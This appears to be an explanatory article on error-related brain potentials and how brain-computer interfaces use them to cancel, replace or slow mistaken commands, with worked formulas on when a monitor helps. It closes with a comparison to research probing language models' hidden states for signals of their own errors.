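Collecting errors takes time. If a cursor goes wrong on 20% of its steps, recording 100 errors takes 500 steps. Experiments usually leave at least two seconds between steps, so this takes about 17 minutes before the monitor can be used.

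A user may not have to repeat the calibration often. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that, in small groups of volunteers, classifiers performed as well several months after calibration as they had at first. The decoder that Iwane and colleagues trained on cursor rotations also transferred between sessions and between errors of different sizes.

A decoder trained on other people can remove the need for calibration. The AUROCs in the table above were measured with such decoders, so an average new user would get a useful monitor immediately, but results vary between people and some would get a much worse one. Wyman and Hirshfield also found that balanced accuracy was lower than AUROC for all the methods, because one fixed threshold doesn't suit everyone. A compromise is to start with other people's data and add a short calibration for each user.

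Moving to a new task changes the timing of the waves, as it did between the cursor, the simulated robot and the real robot. A classifier trained on a peak at 320 milliseconds will use the wrong part of the wave if the peak comes 50 milliseconds later. One remedy is to estimate the delay and shift the old recordings to match the new task, which shortens the new calibration.

Another approach is to use frequency features, which measure the strength of a rhythm but not the exact timing of its peaks. The two negative peaks of the interaction ErrP, at about 250 and 450 milliseconds, are 200 milliseconds apart, which corresponds to 5 Hz, within the theta band (4 to 8 Hz). Moving a wave slightly earlier or later barely changes its theta power as long as it stays inside the window. Omedes and colleagues tested theta power with the same three devices, and accuracy fell less between tasks than it did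 with voltages. Chavarriaga and colleagues call such results encouraging but say they need more thorough testing.

### Decoding while balancing a ball

People who use an interface in daily life will often be doing something else at the same time. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, tested this with 28 volunteers and analysed data from 25. Each volunteer held a board with both hands while imagining clenching one hand to move a cursor left or right. In one condition the board was empty. In the others the volunteer had to keep a 55-gram rubber ball or a 265-gram metal ball inside a marked area. The cursor's movements were scripted, and in each condition 84 were correct and 36 (30%) went the wrong way.

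The volunteers rated the heavy ball as clearly harder, and they kept it in the area on 84.6% of trials, against 95.0% for the light one. The average error waves did not change significantly. Shrinkage LDA gave these balanced accuracies:

| Condition | Trained on the same condition | Trained with the empty board |
|---|---|---|
| Empty board | 67.6% | – |
| Light ball | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| Heavy ball | 61.3% | 60.7% |

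All five figures were above chance. The classifier trained with the empty board did significantly worse on the heavy ball than on the light one, and worse than the classifiers trained and tested on the empty board or on the light ball. The fall from 67.6% to 61.3% was not significant, so it is unclear whether training with the heavy ball would solve the problem. Accuracy might have fallen even though the average waves seemed unchanged because individual trials became more variable.

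Decoding would probably be less accurate for a real user, because Yasuhara and Nambu excluded trials in which the ball left the area or the arm muscles tensed too much. These and other rejections removed 22.6% of all trials. They also cleaned the recordings afterwards, partly by eye. Other kinds of load may weaken the signal itself. Achanccaray and colleagues describe one study in which mental arithmetic reduced the error response to a robot's unexpected stops, and another in which boredom reduced it.

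### Errors without a time marker

All these decoders use a discrete event, either a cursor jump or a tone, to mark when an error signal might occur. Someone who steers a robot arm continuously may notice an error at any moment, with no event to mark when. Breaking the movement into steps would restore the marker, but the interface would then have to wait several hundred milliseconds after every step. Some designs instead add discrete signals to a continuous task, though decoding has been less accurate than in purely stepwise tasks.

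The alternative is to classify a sliding window repeatedly. In *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, Spüler and Niethammer (2015) recorded ten people as they played a video game, steering a cursor around falling blocks. Sometimes the cursor veered off for two seconds regardless of the controls. When the researchers supplied the time of each event, the decoder reached about 65% accuracy for these faults and 75% for collisions with blocks, on data with equal numbers of errors and error-free periods. Eye movements and thumbstick positions gave only 51% to 56%, so the EEG result did not depend mainly on movement.

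Without the time markers, their software classified a new window every 62.5 milliseconds and compared the average of the last three results with a threshold. Frequency features and voltages had performed about equally well with markers, but frequency features worked better without them, probably because a sliding window rarely lines up exactly with the error.

Lopes-Dias and colleagues were the first to do this live. Fifteen people moved a robot arm towards a target by moving their own hand. On 30% of trials the robot stopped unexpectedly and rose five centimetres, and the person regained control only if the software detected an ErrP. The software classified a 450-millisecond window every 18 milliseconds and raised an alarm when two windows in a row exceeded a threshold chosen for that person. It detected 70% of the errors and raised no alarm on 86.8% of the correct trials. *Error-Related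 Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* reports that the same group later detected ErrPs live in people with spinal cord injuries.

The hit rate is somewhat generous because it counts any alarm between the error and the end of the trial, including late ones that may have been accidental. False alarms are the larger problem. Correct trials lasted only about two seconds, so a false alarm on 13.2% of them means roughly four per minute of movement. The researchers recorded these false alarms but did not let them affect the robot, so the volunteers never experienced the interruptions they would have caused.

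## Using error potentials to correct a brain-computer interface

An interface that detects an error potential can cancel the command and let the user try again, or replace the command with its second guess. It can also slow or stop a movement that is still under way. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If the interface cancels a correct command, the user has to repeat it, and if it replaces a correct command, it creates an error. Slowing a correct movement only causes a brief delay.

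### Cancelling the command

Schalk and colleagues found error potentials in interface users in 2000, but they analysed the recordings afterwards and did not try to correct any errors. Parra and colleagues (2003) made an early attempt at live correction, applied to people's own mistakes. According to Chavarriaga and colleagues, the 2003 study decoded with 91% accuracy the brain responses of seven people doing a flanker task, and corrected their key presses as they made them. Errors fell for five of the seven, and the average reduction was 21%.

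Ferrez and Millán estimated in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interaction* (2007) how much cancelling detected errors could help an interface controlled by imagined movement. In recordings from six volunteers, with scripted cursor errors, the software identified the imagined movement 73.1% of the time. It recognised 76.2% of the wrong steps and 81.8% of the right ones.

Three numbers are enough to predict the result of cancelling. Let $p$ be the share of commands that the interface gets right, $s$ the monitor's hit rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The error rate among the commands that the monitor leaves in place is then

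$$\frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{(1-p)(1-s) + p(1-f)}$$

The numerator is the share of commands that are errors the monitor misses. The denominator adds the correct commands it leaves alone. The table works this out for 100 commands, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%:

| | Interface right 70% of the time | Interface right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong commands | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong commands cancelled | 24 | 4 |
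| Correct commands cancelled | 14 | 19 |
| Commands left in place | 62 | 77 |
| Error rate among those | 9.7% | 1.3% |

The less accurate interface benefits a lot, although the monitor cancels 38% of its commands. The more accurate interface's error rate also falls, but the monitor cancels 19 good commands to catch four bad ones. Ferrez and Millán's averages are close to those of the less accurate interface. They imply that the error rate falls from 27% to about 10% and that the monitor cancels a third of the steps.

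Losing 19 good commands to stop four bad ones may be worthwhile if a bad command sends a wheelchair down a staircase. For a cursor or a speller, an error usually costs one extra command to reverse it. A correct command then counts as one step forward, a wrong one as one step back, and a cancelled one as no movement. Cancelling changes the average progress per command by

$$(1-p)s - pf$$

This is positive when the monitor cancels more wrong commands than correct ones. An equivalent condition is $(1-p)s + p(1-f) > p$, where the left side is the monitor's overall accuracy and the right side is the interface's. The monitor therefore has to be right more often than the interface. A monitor with an 80% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate is right 80% of the time, so it speeds up an interface that is less than 80% accurate and slows down one that is more accurate. In practice the requirement is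 stricter, because detecting an error and undoing a step both take time.

The live cursor experiment with two volunteers passes this test easily. The monitor was right on 83 of every 100 steps and the interface on 68. Without correction, 100 steps would have moved the cursor 36 positions closer to its targets (68 forward and 32 back). With correction, they moved it 51 positions closer, about 40% more.

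Chavarriaga and colleagues report a much larger benefit from the same experiment, a threefold increase in the information transfer rate, which measures how many bits of information the commands convey. This rate rises much faster than accuracy. A two-way command conveys only about 0.1 bits if it is right 68% of the time, but about 0.5 bits if it is right 90% of the time. The choice of measure matters even more for the 2007 estimate. Ferrez and Millán calculated an average increase of 124% in bits per step, but the same hit and false-alarm rates imply only about 16% more progress towards the target.

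A larger live test produced a smaller improvement. Kreilinger and colleagues used a similar cursor task with 13 healthy people, and accuracy rose from about 70% to 80%. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, a monitor would need to catch only about half of the errors to produce that gain. Artusi and colleagues simulated cancelling with recordings from six people who imagined fast and slow arm movements. The error rate fell from 26% to 14%, but the monitor discarded 20% of the trials. Chavarriaga and colleagues caution that many such studies scripted the interface's commands to keep its error rate constant, so they do not show how the complete system would perform.

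### Cancelling letters in a speller

Dal Seno and colleagues built the first speller that cancelled letters during live use, and their results show that a weak monitor achieves little. Two people used the speller to write words of their own choosing. For the first, the monitor deleted 23 of 35 wrong letters and 23 of 74 right ones. The monitor and the speller were therefore equally accurate (68%), so by the rule above the monitor should have given no benefit. They calculated a gain of 1.0011, where 1 means no change. For the second user, the monitor deleted 38 wrong letters and 46 right ones, and the gain was 0.87, a loss of about 13%.

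Dal Seno and colleagues did not adjust the alarm threshold to each user. Doing so might have avoided the loss. They concluded that the error detector, which gets only one response per letter, has to be more accurate than the detector that chooses the letters.

*Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* (Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder, 2012) reports much better results with 11 healthy people. The speller shows six groups of letters one after another in the centre of the screen, and then the letters of the chosen group, so the user doesn't have to look around a grid. If the monitor detects an error potential after either choice, a red X appears and the sequence starts again.

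Schmidt and colleagues set the threshold so that false alarms would stay below about 5%. The monitor was right 89.1% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.90, and average speed rose about 30%, from 1.7 to 2.2 characters a minute. They report a 49% increase, which is close to the average of the individual percentage gains and so gives more weight to people who started slowly, such as one who went from 0.9 to 2.4 characters a minute.

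The comparison may somewhat overstate the monitor's benefit. Schmidt and colleagues chose each person's number of repetitions so that the speller's accuracy would be only a little above 70%, which left many errors to correct. Some people might have typed faster without a monitor if the speller had used more repetitions.

The benefit also depended on the task used to train the monitor. To collect errors quickly, Schmidt and colleagues first had people choose letters by pressing a key, and made the computer pick the wrong letter about 15% of the time. A monitor trained on these recordings had an AUROC of only 0.79 in the real speller and did not make typing significantly faster. They trained the successful monitor on errors from the speller itself, after four blocks of typing.

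Spüler and colleagues tested a speller with six people from the group such interfaces are mainly designed for. Five had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and one had Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Correction increased the information conveyed per letter selection by 0.37 bits in these users, compared with 0.73 bits in eight able-bodied people of similar age and 0.44 bits in nine younger ones. The error potentials of the users with ALS resembled those of healthy people. Schmidt and colleagues cite an earlier report on four patients, in which the monitor was right 71% of the time and the bit rate rose by 36%. By the progress rule, a monitor with that accuracy saves time only if the speller is right less than 71% of the time.

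Spellers that use imagined movement pose another difficulty, because the user has to evaluate the last command while preparing the next. Bevilacqua, Perdikis and Millán (2020), in *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, tested this with ten people who believed they were controlling such a speller. The computer was actually replaying old recordings, and it moved the wrong way about 20% of the time. The error potential was still detectable when a bar showed people what the interface was about to do, including its errors. The detector was right 74% of the time with the bar and 78% without it, a difference that was not significant.

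But commands in that experiment were right 80% of the time, so cancelling them at these rates would probably have hurt the average user slightly more than it helped. A higher threshold might have reversed that. Bevilacqua and colleagues conclude that a speller would still need a backspace.

Implanted electrodes can give a clearer signal than EEG. In 2017 Even-Chen and colleagues used them to detect errors from activity in the motor cortex, the area that controls movement, while monkeys selected targets on a grid with a cursor. The system deleted a selection when the monkey's brain activity suggested it was wrong. When the activity suggested that a wrong selection was coming, the system gave the monkey more time to move away. Stanford, which offers the method for licensing, reports 93% accuracy after a selection, 83% before it, and a 20% increase in typing rate. *Feasibility of Automatic Error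 Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, found that errors also changed motor cortex activity in two people with implants.

### Replacing the command with the second guess

An interface usually ranks its options before it chooses one. When the monitor raises an alarm, the interface can therefore switch to its second choice and save the user a repetition. Let $r$ be the probability that the second choice is right when the first was wrong. Replacement changes the interface's accuracy by

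$$(1-p)sr - pf$$

The first term is the share of commands that change from wrong to right, and the second is the share that change from right to wrong. Every false alarm produces an error because it replaces a correct first choice with the second choice.

Suppose the hit rate is 80%, the false-alarm rate is 20% and the second choice is right half the time. If the interface's accuracy before correction is *p*, correction changes it by 0.4(1 − *p*) − 0.2*p*, which is zero when *p* is two-thirds. An interface that is right 50% of the time improves to 60%, but one that is right 70% of the time drops to 68%. Lowering the false-alarm rate alone to 5% would raise the break-even accuracy to 89%.

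Replacing a flagged letter with the interface's second choice can also be slower than cancelling it. Suppose a wrong letter takes one backspace to remove, the interface is 70% accurate, and the monitor catches 80% of errors but also flags 20% of correct letters. Replacing is then faster only if the second choice is right at least 79% of the time when the first choice was wrong.

If there are only two options and the first choice was wrong, the other must be right. Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues tested this case in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017) with Baxter, an industrial robot with arms and a screen that displays a face. Lights showed the person which of two objects the robot should reach for. The robot, programmed to choose correctly 70% of the time, then moved its arm sideways towards one of them. A computer analysed the next 800 milliseconds of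 the person's EEG. If it detected an error potential, the robot displayed an embarrassed expression and reached for the other object.

Five people with no special training controlled the robot in this way, and the researchers left out one who had been meditating. The experiment showed that a person could redirect a robot live by noticing its mistakes, but not that the robot became more accurate. With two options, the final choice is right exactly when the monitor is right, and the monitor was right only 64% of the time in a later analysis that used all the data from each session. Live performance was worse, and the robot would have chosen correctly more often if it had ignored the EEG.

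The threshold contributed to this because Salazar-Gomez and colleagues gave more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms, reasoning that a missed error could disrupt a process or injure someone. That makes sense if the robot stops when it receives an alarm, but if it switches targets instead, every false alarm makes it reach for the wrong one.

The experiment's more promising result was that people produced a second error potential when the monitor was wrong, whether the robot switched away from the right object or continued towards the wrong one. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues call this a secondary error. On average it was about twice as large as the first, perhaps because the person was now waiting for the robot to obey.

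The secondary response was also easier to recognise. In recordings analysed afterwards, the classifier was right 74% of the time overall, and 87% of the time when detecting only cases in which the robot had wrongly switched away from the correct object. If a live system performed as well and let the robot switch once more, the robot's final choice would be right about 74% of the time, only slightly better than the 70% it started with. The robot would also have to wait for two classifications.

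### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Several studies found that monitors helped the least accurate interfaces most. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, the four people with the lowest spelling accuracy roughly doubled their speed or more. The fitted lines for typing with and without the monitor crossed at 95% spelling accuracy, above which the monitor slowed people down. The progress rule predicts a similar break-even accuracy of $s/(s+f)$, which is 94% for a hit rate $s$ of 80% and a false-alarm rate $f$ of 5%. Spüler and colleagues also found larger gains at lower spelling accuracy. In Ferrez and Millán's 2007 estimate, the bit rate rose by 187% for the person with the least accurate interface and by 82% for the one with the most accurate.

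Perrin and colleagues (2012) found the opposite in 16 healthy people using a speller that replaced a letter with its second guess. Participants who spelled more accurately improved more, and they also had slightly fewer false alarms.

Both results are possible because the formulas predict larger gains at lower accuracy only if nothing else changes, and other factors may change too. Chavarriaga and colleagues note that attention affects both the P300 and the error potential, so the speller and the monitor may both be less accurate when someone is tired or distracted. When the P300 is weak, the correct letter is also probably less likely to be the speller's second guess.

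The table compares two invented users. Both monitors have a 60% hit rate, but the less accurate speller comes with more false alarms and poorer second guesses. The last two rows give the results per 100 letters:

| | More accurate speller | Less accurate speller |
|---|---|---|
| Letters right without a monitor | 90% | 65% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 20% |
| Second guess right after an error | 70% | 30% |
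| Cancelling: errors caught minus good letters lost | 6 − 2.7 = +3.3 | 21 − 13 = +8 |
| Replacing: letters corrected minus letters spoiled | 4.2 − 2.7 = +1.5 | 6.3 − 13 = −6.7 |

Cancelling helps the less accurate speller more, as Schmidt and colleagues found, while replacement helps only the more accurate one, in line with Perrin and colleagues' result. Schmidt and colleagues also aimed for the same low false-alarm rate for every user, which removed much of the disadvantage weak spellers would otherwise have had.

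Two people were exceptions and typed more slowly with correction, which suggests that the monitor's quality matters as well as the speller's. One already spelled well without it and had a false-alarm rate of almost 10%. The other had the least accurate monitor in the group, with an AUROC of 0.75. The two studies had only 11 and 16 participants, so chance may also explain part of their disagreement.

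Users may not welcome a monitor even when it works. The monitor detected errors accurately for some of Perrin and colleagues' volunteers, but they preferred the speller without it because they didn't notice any benefit. False alarms are easy to notice, because the user watches a correct letter disappear or change. Chavarriaga and colleagues expect false alarms to matter less when the interface uses error potentials only as a training signal.

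### Slowing or stopping a movement

A monitor can correct a continuous movement by changing its speed, since there is no single command to cancel. Wallace, Benyamini and colleagues tried this in *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups* (2023), using monkeys with electrodes in the motor cortex. The monkeys had to move virtual fingers on a screen to target positions and hold them there. The software counted a movement as an error if a finger moved away from its target for 200 milliseconds.

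When the detector raised an alarm, the software stopped the finger for 200 milliseconds and then ignored further alarms for 400 milliseconds so that the finger couldn't get stuck. Wallace and colleagues considered reversing the movement instead, but a false alarm would have pushed the finger away from its target. They also aimed to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, and as a result the detector caught only 28.1% of the errors in live use.

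Live correction helped with one part of the task, even at this low hit rate. It was tested on two days in only one of the two monkeys, because the other was unavailable. The monkey's middle, ring and small fingers, which moved as one group, spent 30% less time drifting in and out of the target on the first day and 23% less on the second. The total time to reach the targets also fell, but not significantly.

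Error detection may not explain all of the improvement. Most errors happened while the fingers were already inside the target, where almost any pause helps them stay there, and Wallace and colleagues describe one false alarm that helped in this way. They compared correction with no correction, but not with pauses at random moments, which would have shown how much the detector itself contributed. Detection was more accurate outside the target. A detector trained and tested only on movements there caught 58% of errors at a false-alarm rate below 5%, compared with 34% for one trained and tested inside the target.

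In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) studied people with spinal cord injuries and motor cortex implants who moved a cursor by imagining movements. A classifier checked every 80 milliseconds of brain activity for errors, defined as the cursor moving away from the target. When it detected one, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30% of the decoded value. The software slowed the cursor instead of stopping it so that users could still see where it was going and correct it.

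Slowing reduces both the benefit of a hit and the cost of a false alarm. In terms of average progress towards the target, it changes the result of a complete stop by the same factor for both:

$$0.7 \times \left[(1-p)s - pf\right]$$

Here $p$ is the share of the time that the cursor moves towards its target, assuming that its speed is otherwise constant. The break-even point is the same as for cancelling, so the classifier's accuracy still has to exceed $p$. Gontier and colleagues tested almost exactly this, and in recordings from all four participants the classifier did better than one that always gave the more common answer. However, they used only recordings in which the cursor was moving the wrong way at least 30% of the time (25% for the best user), and this baseline would be harder to beat if users had better control of the cursor.

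Three of the four participants then used the system live. The researchers alternated sets of 40 trials with and without slowing and compared six measures:

| Participant | Control without slowing | Significant improvements |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | Poor, with few working electrodes | Success rate, targets reached per second, reported difficulty |
| P2 | Reduced, nearly ten years after the implant | All six measures |
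| P4 | Close to 100% success | Deviation from the ideal path, reported difficulty |

The pattern fits the formula. P4, who made few errors, did not reach targets any faster but followed a straighter path and found the task easier. The evidence is limited because each participant completed only four to seven sessions and could notice that the cursor behaved differently.

A slower cursor might be easier to control regardless of when it slows down. Gontier and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, because the average speed often did not fall significantly. A test with a cursor that was always slightly slower would settle the question.

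The classifier also worked in tasks the researchers had not trained it on. With slowing, P2 reached more targets per second in a game that involved picking up and dragging objects. P4 also finished sooner with slowing in a video game that required holding a cup still under an ice dispenser with a virtual robot arm. Both tasks require steadiness more than speed, and slowing should help most in such tasks. However, the classifier needs new training every day, using 40 trials in which the computer is given the target's location.

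Gontier and colleagues also found that motor cortex activity changed before the cursor went wrong. When they trained the classifier to treat the 200 milliseconds before each error as part of the error, it detected errors sooner without becoming significantly less accurate. They suggest that people can tell that the cursor is about to go off course, but also considered that the change in brain activity might itself send the cursor the wrong way. Activity before and during errors contained less information about the person's intended direction, which is compatible with either explanation. If the second is right, the classifier detects a deteriorating movement command, whereas an error potential reflects the user's recognition of a mistake.

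## Whether language models carry a signal of their own errors

Any error signal in a language model has to come from the network that made the error, whereas in a brain-computer interface the user's brain can flag the system's mistakes.

### What the answer's probability can show

A model chooses its answer using the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.5, Canberra 0.3 and Melbourne 0.2. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable option, it answers Sydney. The same probabilities can't also identify Canberra as the better answer, because Sydney's is the highest. To reject Sydney for another city, the model needs a partly separate evaluation that weighs the options differently, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order theory of human confidence.

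The probability is still useful to a monitor. A probability of 0.5 means that the answer is as likely to be wrong as right, and a monitor can flag such answers even if it has no better answer. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this with simple two-way judgements about images. They measured the gap between the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, for the two answers. When the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B compared the contrast of two patches, the gap predicted whether its answer was right with an AUROC of 0.91, while the difficulty of the image predicted this with an AUROC of 0.86. On easier images, the gap grew for right answers but shrank for wrong ones.

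So a model can rank its answers by risk of error without a second evaluation, but it needs a second evaluation to conclude that a particular answer is wrong and another is better.

### Early evidence

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that language models could estimate fairly accurately whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. A year later Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. According to Kumaran and colleagues, these classifiers were right 60% to 80% of the time, worked across topics and did better than asking the model directly. In 2024 Orgad and colleagues found that the signal of an answer's correctness was strongest at the tokens containing the answer, and that a model could encode the right answer while repeatedly giving a wrong one.

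Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied mistakes as they happened in small models trained only on correct solutions to computer-generated mathematics problems. Each step of a solution begins by naming the quantity to calculate next, and the models usually erred by naming one that depended on values they had not yet calculated. The researchers used a probe on the hidden state just after the name to predict whether the model could calculate that quantity yet.

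The probe was right 99% of the time across all the quantities in a problem, but it detected only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. Ye and colleagues call the models' internal states "regretful", and suggest that naming the quantity shifts the model's attention to calculating it, which exposes the missing values. The 60% figure is more relevant to a monitor. A model is most likely to name the wrong quantity when its hidden states already misrepresent what it can calculate, so its real mistakes are harder to detect than the average case.

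### The hidden state just after the answer

Studies led by Dharshan Kumaran at Google DeepMind have closely examined the hidden state at the first token after the answer, usually a line break. Because a language model processes text in one direction, this state can depend on the question and the answer but not on any later text.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, first asked when a model computes the confidence it reports. In Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, information about confidence was already present at the line break, before the model processed the request for a rating. They tested this by swapping hidden states between questions. When they inserted the state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the reported confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. It fell more than when the inserted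 state came from another high-confidence question, so the state carried information about confidence as well as content.

In the follow-up, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the same hidden state supports error detection. Gemma first answered 7,227 trivia questions in a few words, without written reasoning, and rated its confidence. In a second prompt, the researchers showed it each question with its own answer and asked it to reply Y if the answer was correct and N if not. In a third, they asked for what it now believed was the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% for the first answers to 79.2% for the last. The first answers came from greedy decoding, so the gain was not due to replacing unlucky random choices.

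The researchers then trained probes on the hidden state at the line break in the second prompt, before the instruction to verify. They compared the probes with classifiers that used the model's outputs, such as the probability of the answer and the stated confidence:

| What the classifier predicts | Questions | AUROC from outputs | AUROC from the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will say Y or N | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
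| The same, for wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model will change a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the changed answer will be right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

In the first row, the hidden state did better even though the output-based classifier also had access to whether the answer was correct, which a working monitor would not have. The second row is closer to a test of the second-order idea. Among wrong answers, the answer's probability barely predicted whether the model would reject it (AUROC 0.53), while stated confidence did better (0.70) and the hidden state better still. Whether the model rejects an answer therefore depends on more than the probability that selected it.

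The last row concerns errors that the model can fix. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. None of its outputs helped predict which changes would succeed, and its hidden state helped only slightly. A system that used the hidden state to choose which answers to retry would still waste many attempts.

The score was much higher, at 0.81 to 0.86, when Gemma checked wrong answers written by another model, GPT-4o. But Gemma had originally answered most of those questions correctly, so the probe may have partly detected whether Gemma could answer the question.

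Question difficulty does not seem to explain the main result. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer each question 20 times and trained another probe to predict how often Gemma would be right. This probe's weights were almost perpendicular to the verdict probe's, with a cosine similarity of 0.007 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is the same direction). A classifier that used only the text's vocabulary and length predicted the verdict barely above chance.

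The findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B. Predicting the verdict from the hidden state gave an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.860 from outputs. For predicting the success of changed answers, the AUROCs were 0.679 and 0.575. Gemma showed a similar pattern in a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. However, a verdict probe trained on trivia scored only 0.587 on the sentence task, while one trained on the sentence task scored 0.934 on trivia.

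### Testing whether the model uses the signal

A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. To test for this, Kumaran and colleagues changed hidden states while Gemma verified its answers to 1,000 questions, and measured the effect on its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones:

$$d' = z(\text{Y rate for right answers}) - z(\text{Y rate for wrong answers})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the model outputs Y equally often for right and wrong answers, $d'$ is zero.

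In the first test, the researchers replaced the tokens of each answer with averages from other questions, so that Gemma no longer had access to the answer. This cut $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer. Restoring it at the line break in layer 30 raised $d'$ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the drop. A probe could also read the verdict at the next token, but restoring that token had no effect, so only the line break's copy of the information affected the verdict.

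In the second test, they left the answer intact and replaced individual hidden states with averages. Replacing only the line break's state made no difference. At layer 27, replacing the state at the last token of the answer lowered $d'$ from about 1.2 to 0.82, and replacing both states lowered it to 0.31. The two positions therefore carry overlapping information. The line break's hidden state can restore most of the model's error detection, but the model can also detect errors without it.

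### Predicting the verdict and predicting the truth

The AUROC of 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts the model's own verdict, and that verdict is often wrong. Gemma said Y to 98% of its right answers and also to 68% of its wrong ones. Used as an error monitor, its verdict would therefore have a hit rate of 32% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, rejecting about 78 of 245 wrong answers and 15 of 755 right ones in 1,000 questions. Connecting that point to the corners of the ROC plot with straight lines gives an AUROC of only 0.65, so a probe that reproduced every Y and N perfectly would still be a weak error detector.

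Some of the missed errors result from a lenient threshold. Gemma was strongly biased towards Y, and a graded score with a stricter threshold could catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Qwen was less biased towards Y, which it output for 50% of its wrong answers and 95% of its right ones.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, answered 2,000 four-option factual questions. Later it had to choose between showing each answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Two probes read the hidden state just after the answer, before the model had received any information about this choice. One predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while the other, trained to predict whether the answer was right, reached 0.66. Their weights were again almost perpendicular (−0.01).

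Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the network computes the choice from its hidden states, while correctness depends on facts that those states may not contain. But the result shows that the strongest signal at this position represents whether the model will keep its answer. Stated confidence had the same bias. Across eight models, including four that reason in writing before they answer, it predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

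A monitor should learn from labels that mark answers as correct or incorrect, because a probe trained on the model's own judgments of its answers will reproduce the model's misplaced confidence.

### Checks that run too early

Sometimes a model has the information it needs to detect an error but doesn't use it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" and asked whether they were valid. All four models could complete the sum correctly. When only the result of the sum or only the final answer was wrong, they judged between about 60% and 99% of the test pairs correctly. When both had the same wrong number, as in the example, accuracy fell sharply, to 12% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

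The models mostly compared digits. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the check to attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, in the lower and middle layers. These heads responded to whether the two numbers matched. The correct sum became readable only in higher layers, after the comparison. When they added the hidden state from layer 22 to layer 1 at the next digit, Qwen's accuracy on errors where the two numbers matched rose by about 81 percentage points.

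These were tiny models checking sums into which researchers had inserted errors, so larger models may not have the same weakness. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) also reports a gap between what a model represents and what it outputs. When the model chose a wrong answer in a task with about 50 possible answers, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time.

Layers run in a fixed order, so a middle layer can't use a result that only a later layer produces. But once the model writes the result down, every layer can use it when processing the following tokens. This is one reason to expect better self-checking from reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer.

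### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and try another approach. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training may have taught these models to act on an error signal that ordinary models already have. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They compared a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with Llama-3.1-8B, the model it came from. They averaged the original model's hidden states over text shortly before a backtrack and over other text, and took the difference as a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's hidden states made it backtrack more, but adding it to the original model's hidden states did not have this effect.

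The most effective direction came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, typically at the start of the preceding sentence, so something in the hidden states changes before the model writes "Wait". *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) studied the same reasoning model and found internal features that made "wait" more or less likely. Changing them led the model to start again, express doubt or double-check.

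Neither study shows that the trigger is an error signal. A model might backtrack routinely, or in response to signs that the problem is hard. Ward and colleagues also found that their direction was a poor probe, because it was present throughout the text and the model sometimes backtracked without it. They think it is one of several triggers.

The evidence that changes of answer can reflect correction is better for latent reasoning models, which reason by repeatedly updating their hidden states without writing the steps down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three steps and another then replaced it. This happened on 32% of questions. In 72% of the reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. Accuracy was 34% higher on questions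 with a reversal than on those without, but the two groups contained different questions, so the figure doesn't measure how much reversing helped. The model ended on the right answer in 52% of the reversals.

### How far the comparison with the brain holds

The model's signal resembles the response to one's own slip more than the interaction ErrP:

| | Interaction ErrP | Response to one's own slip | Language model after its answer |
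|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | The interface | The person | The model |
| Source of the signal | The user's brain | The same person's brain | The same network |
| What can reveal the error | The user knows what they intended | The brain keeps processing after the key press | The network processes the complete answer |

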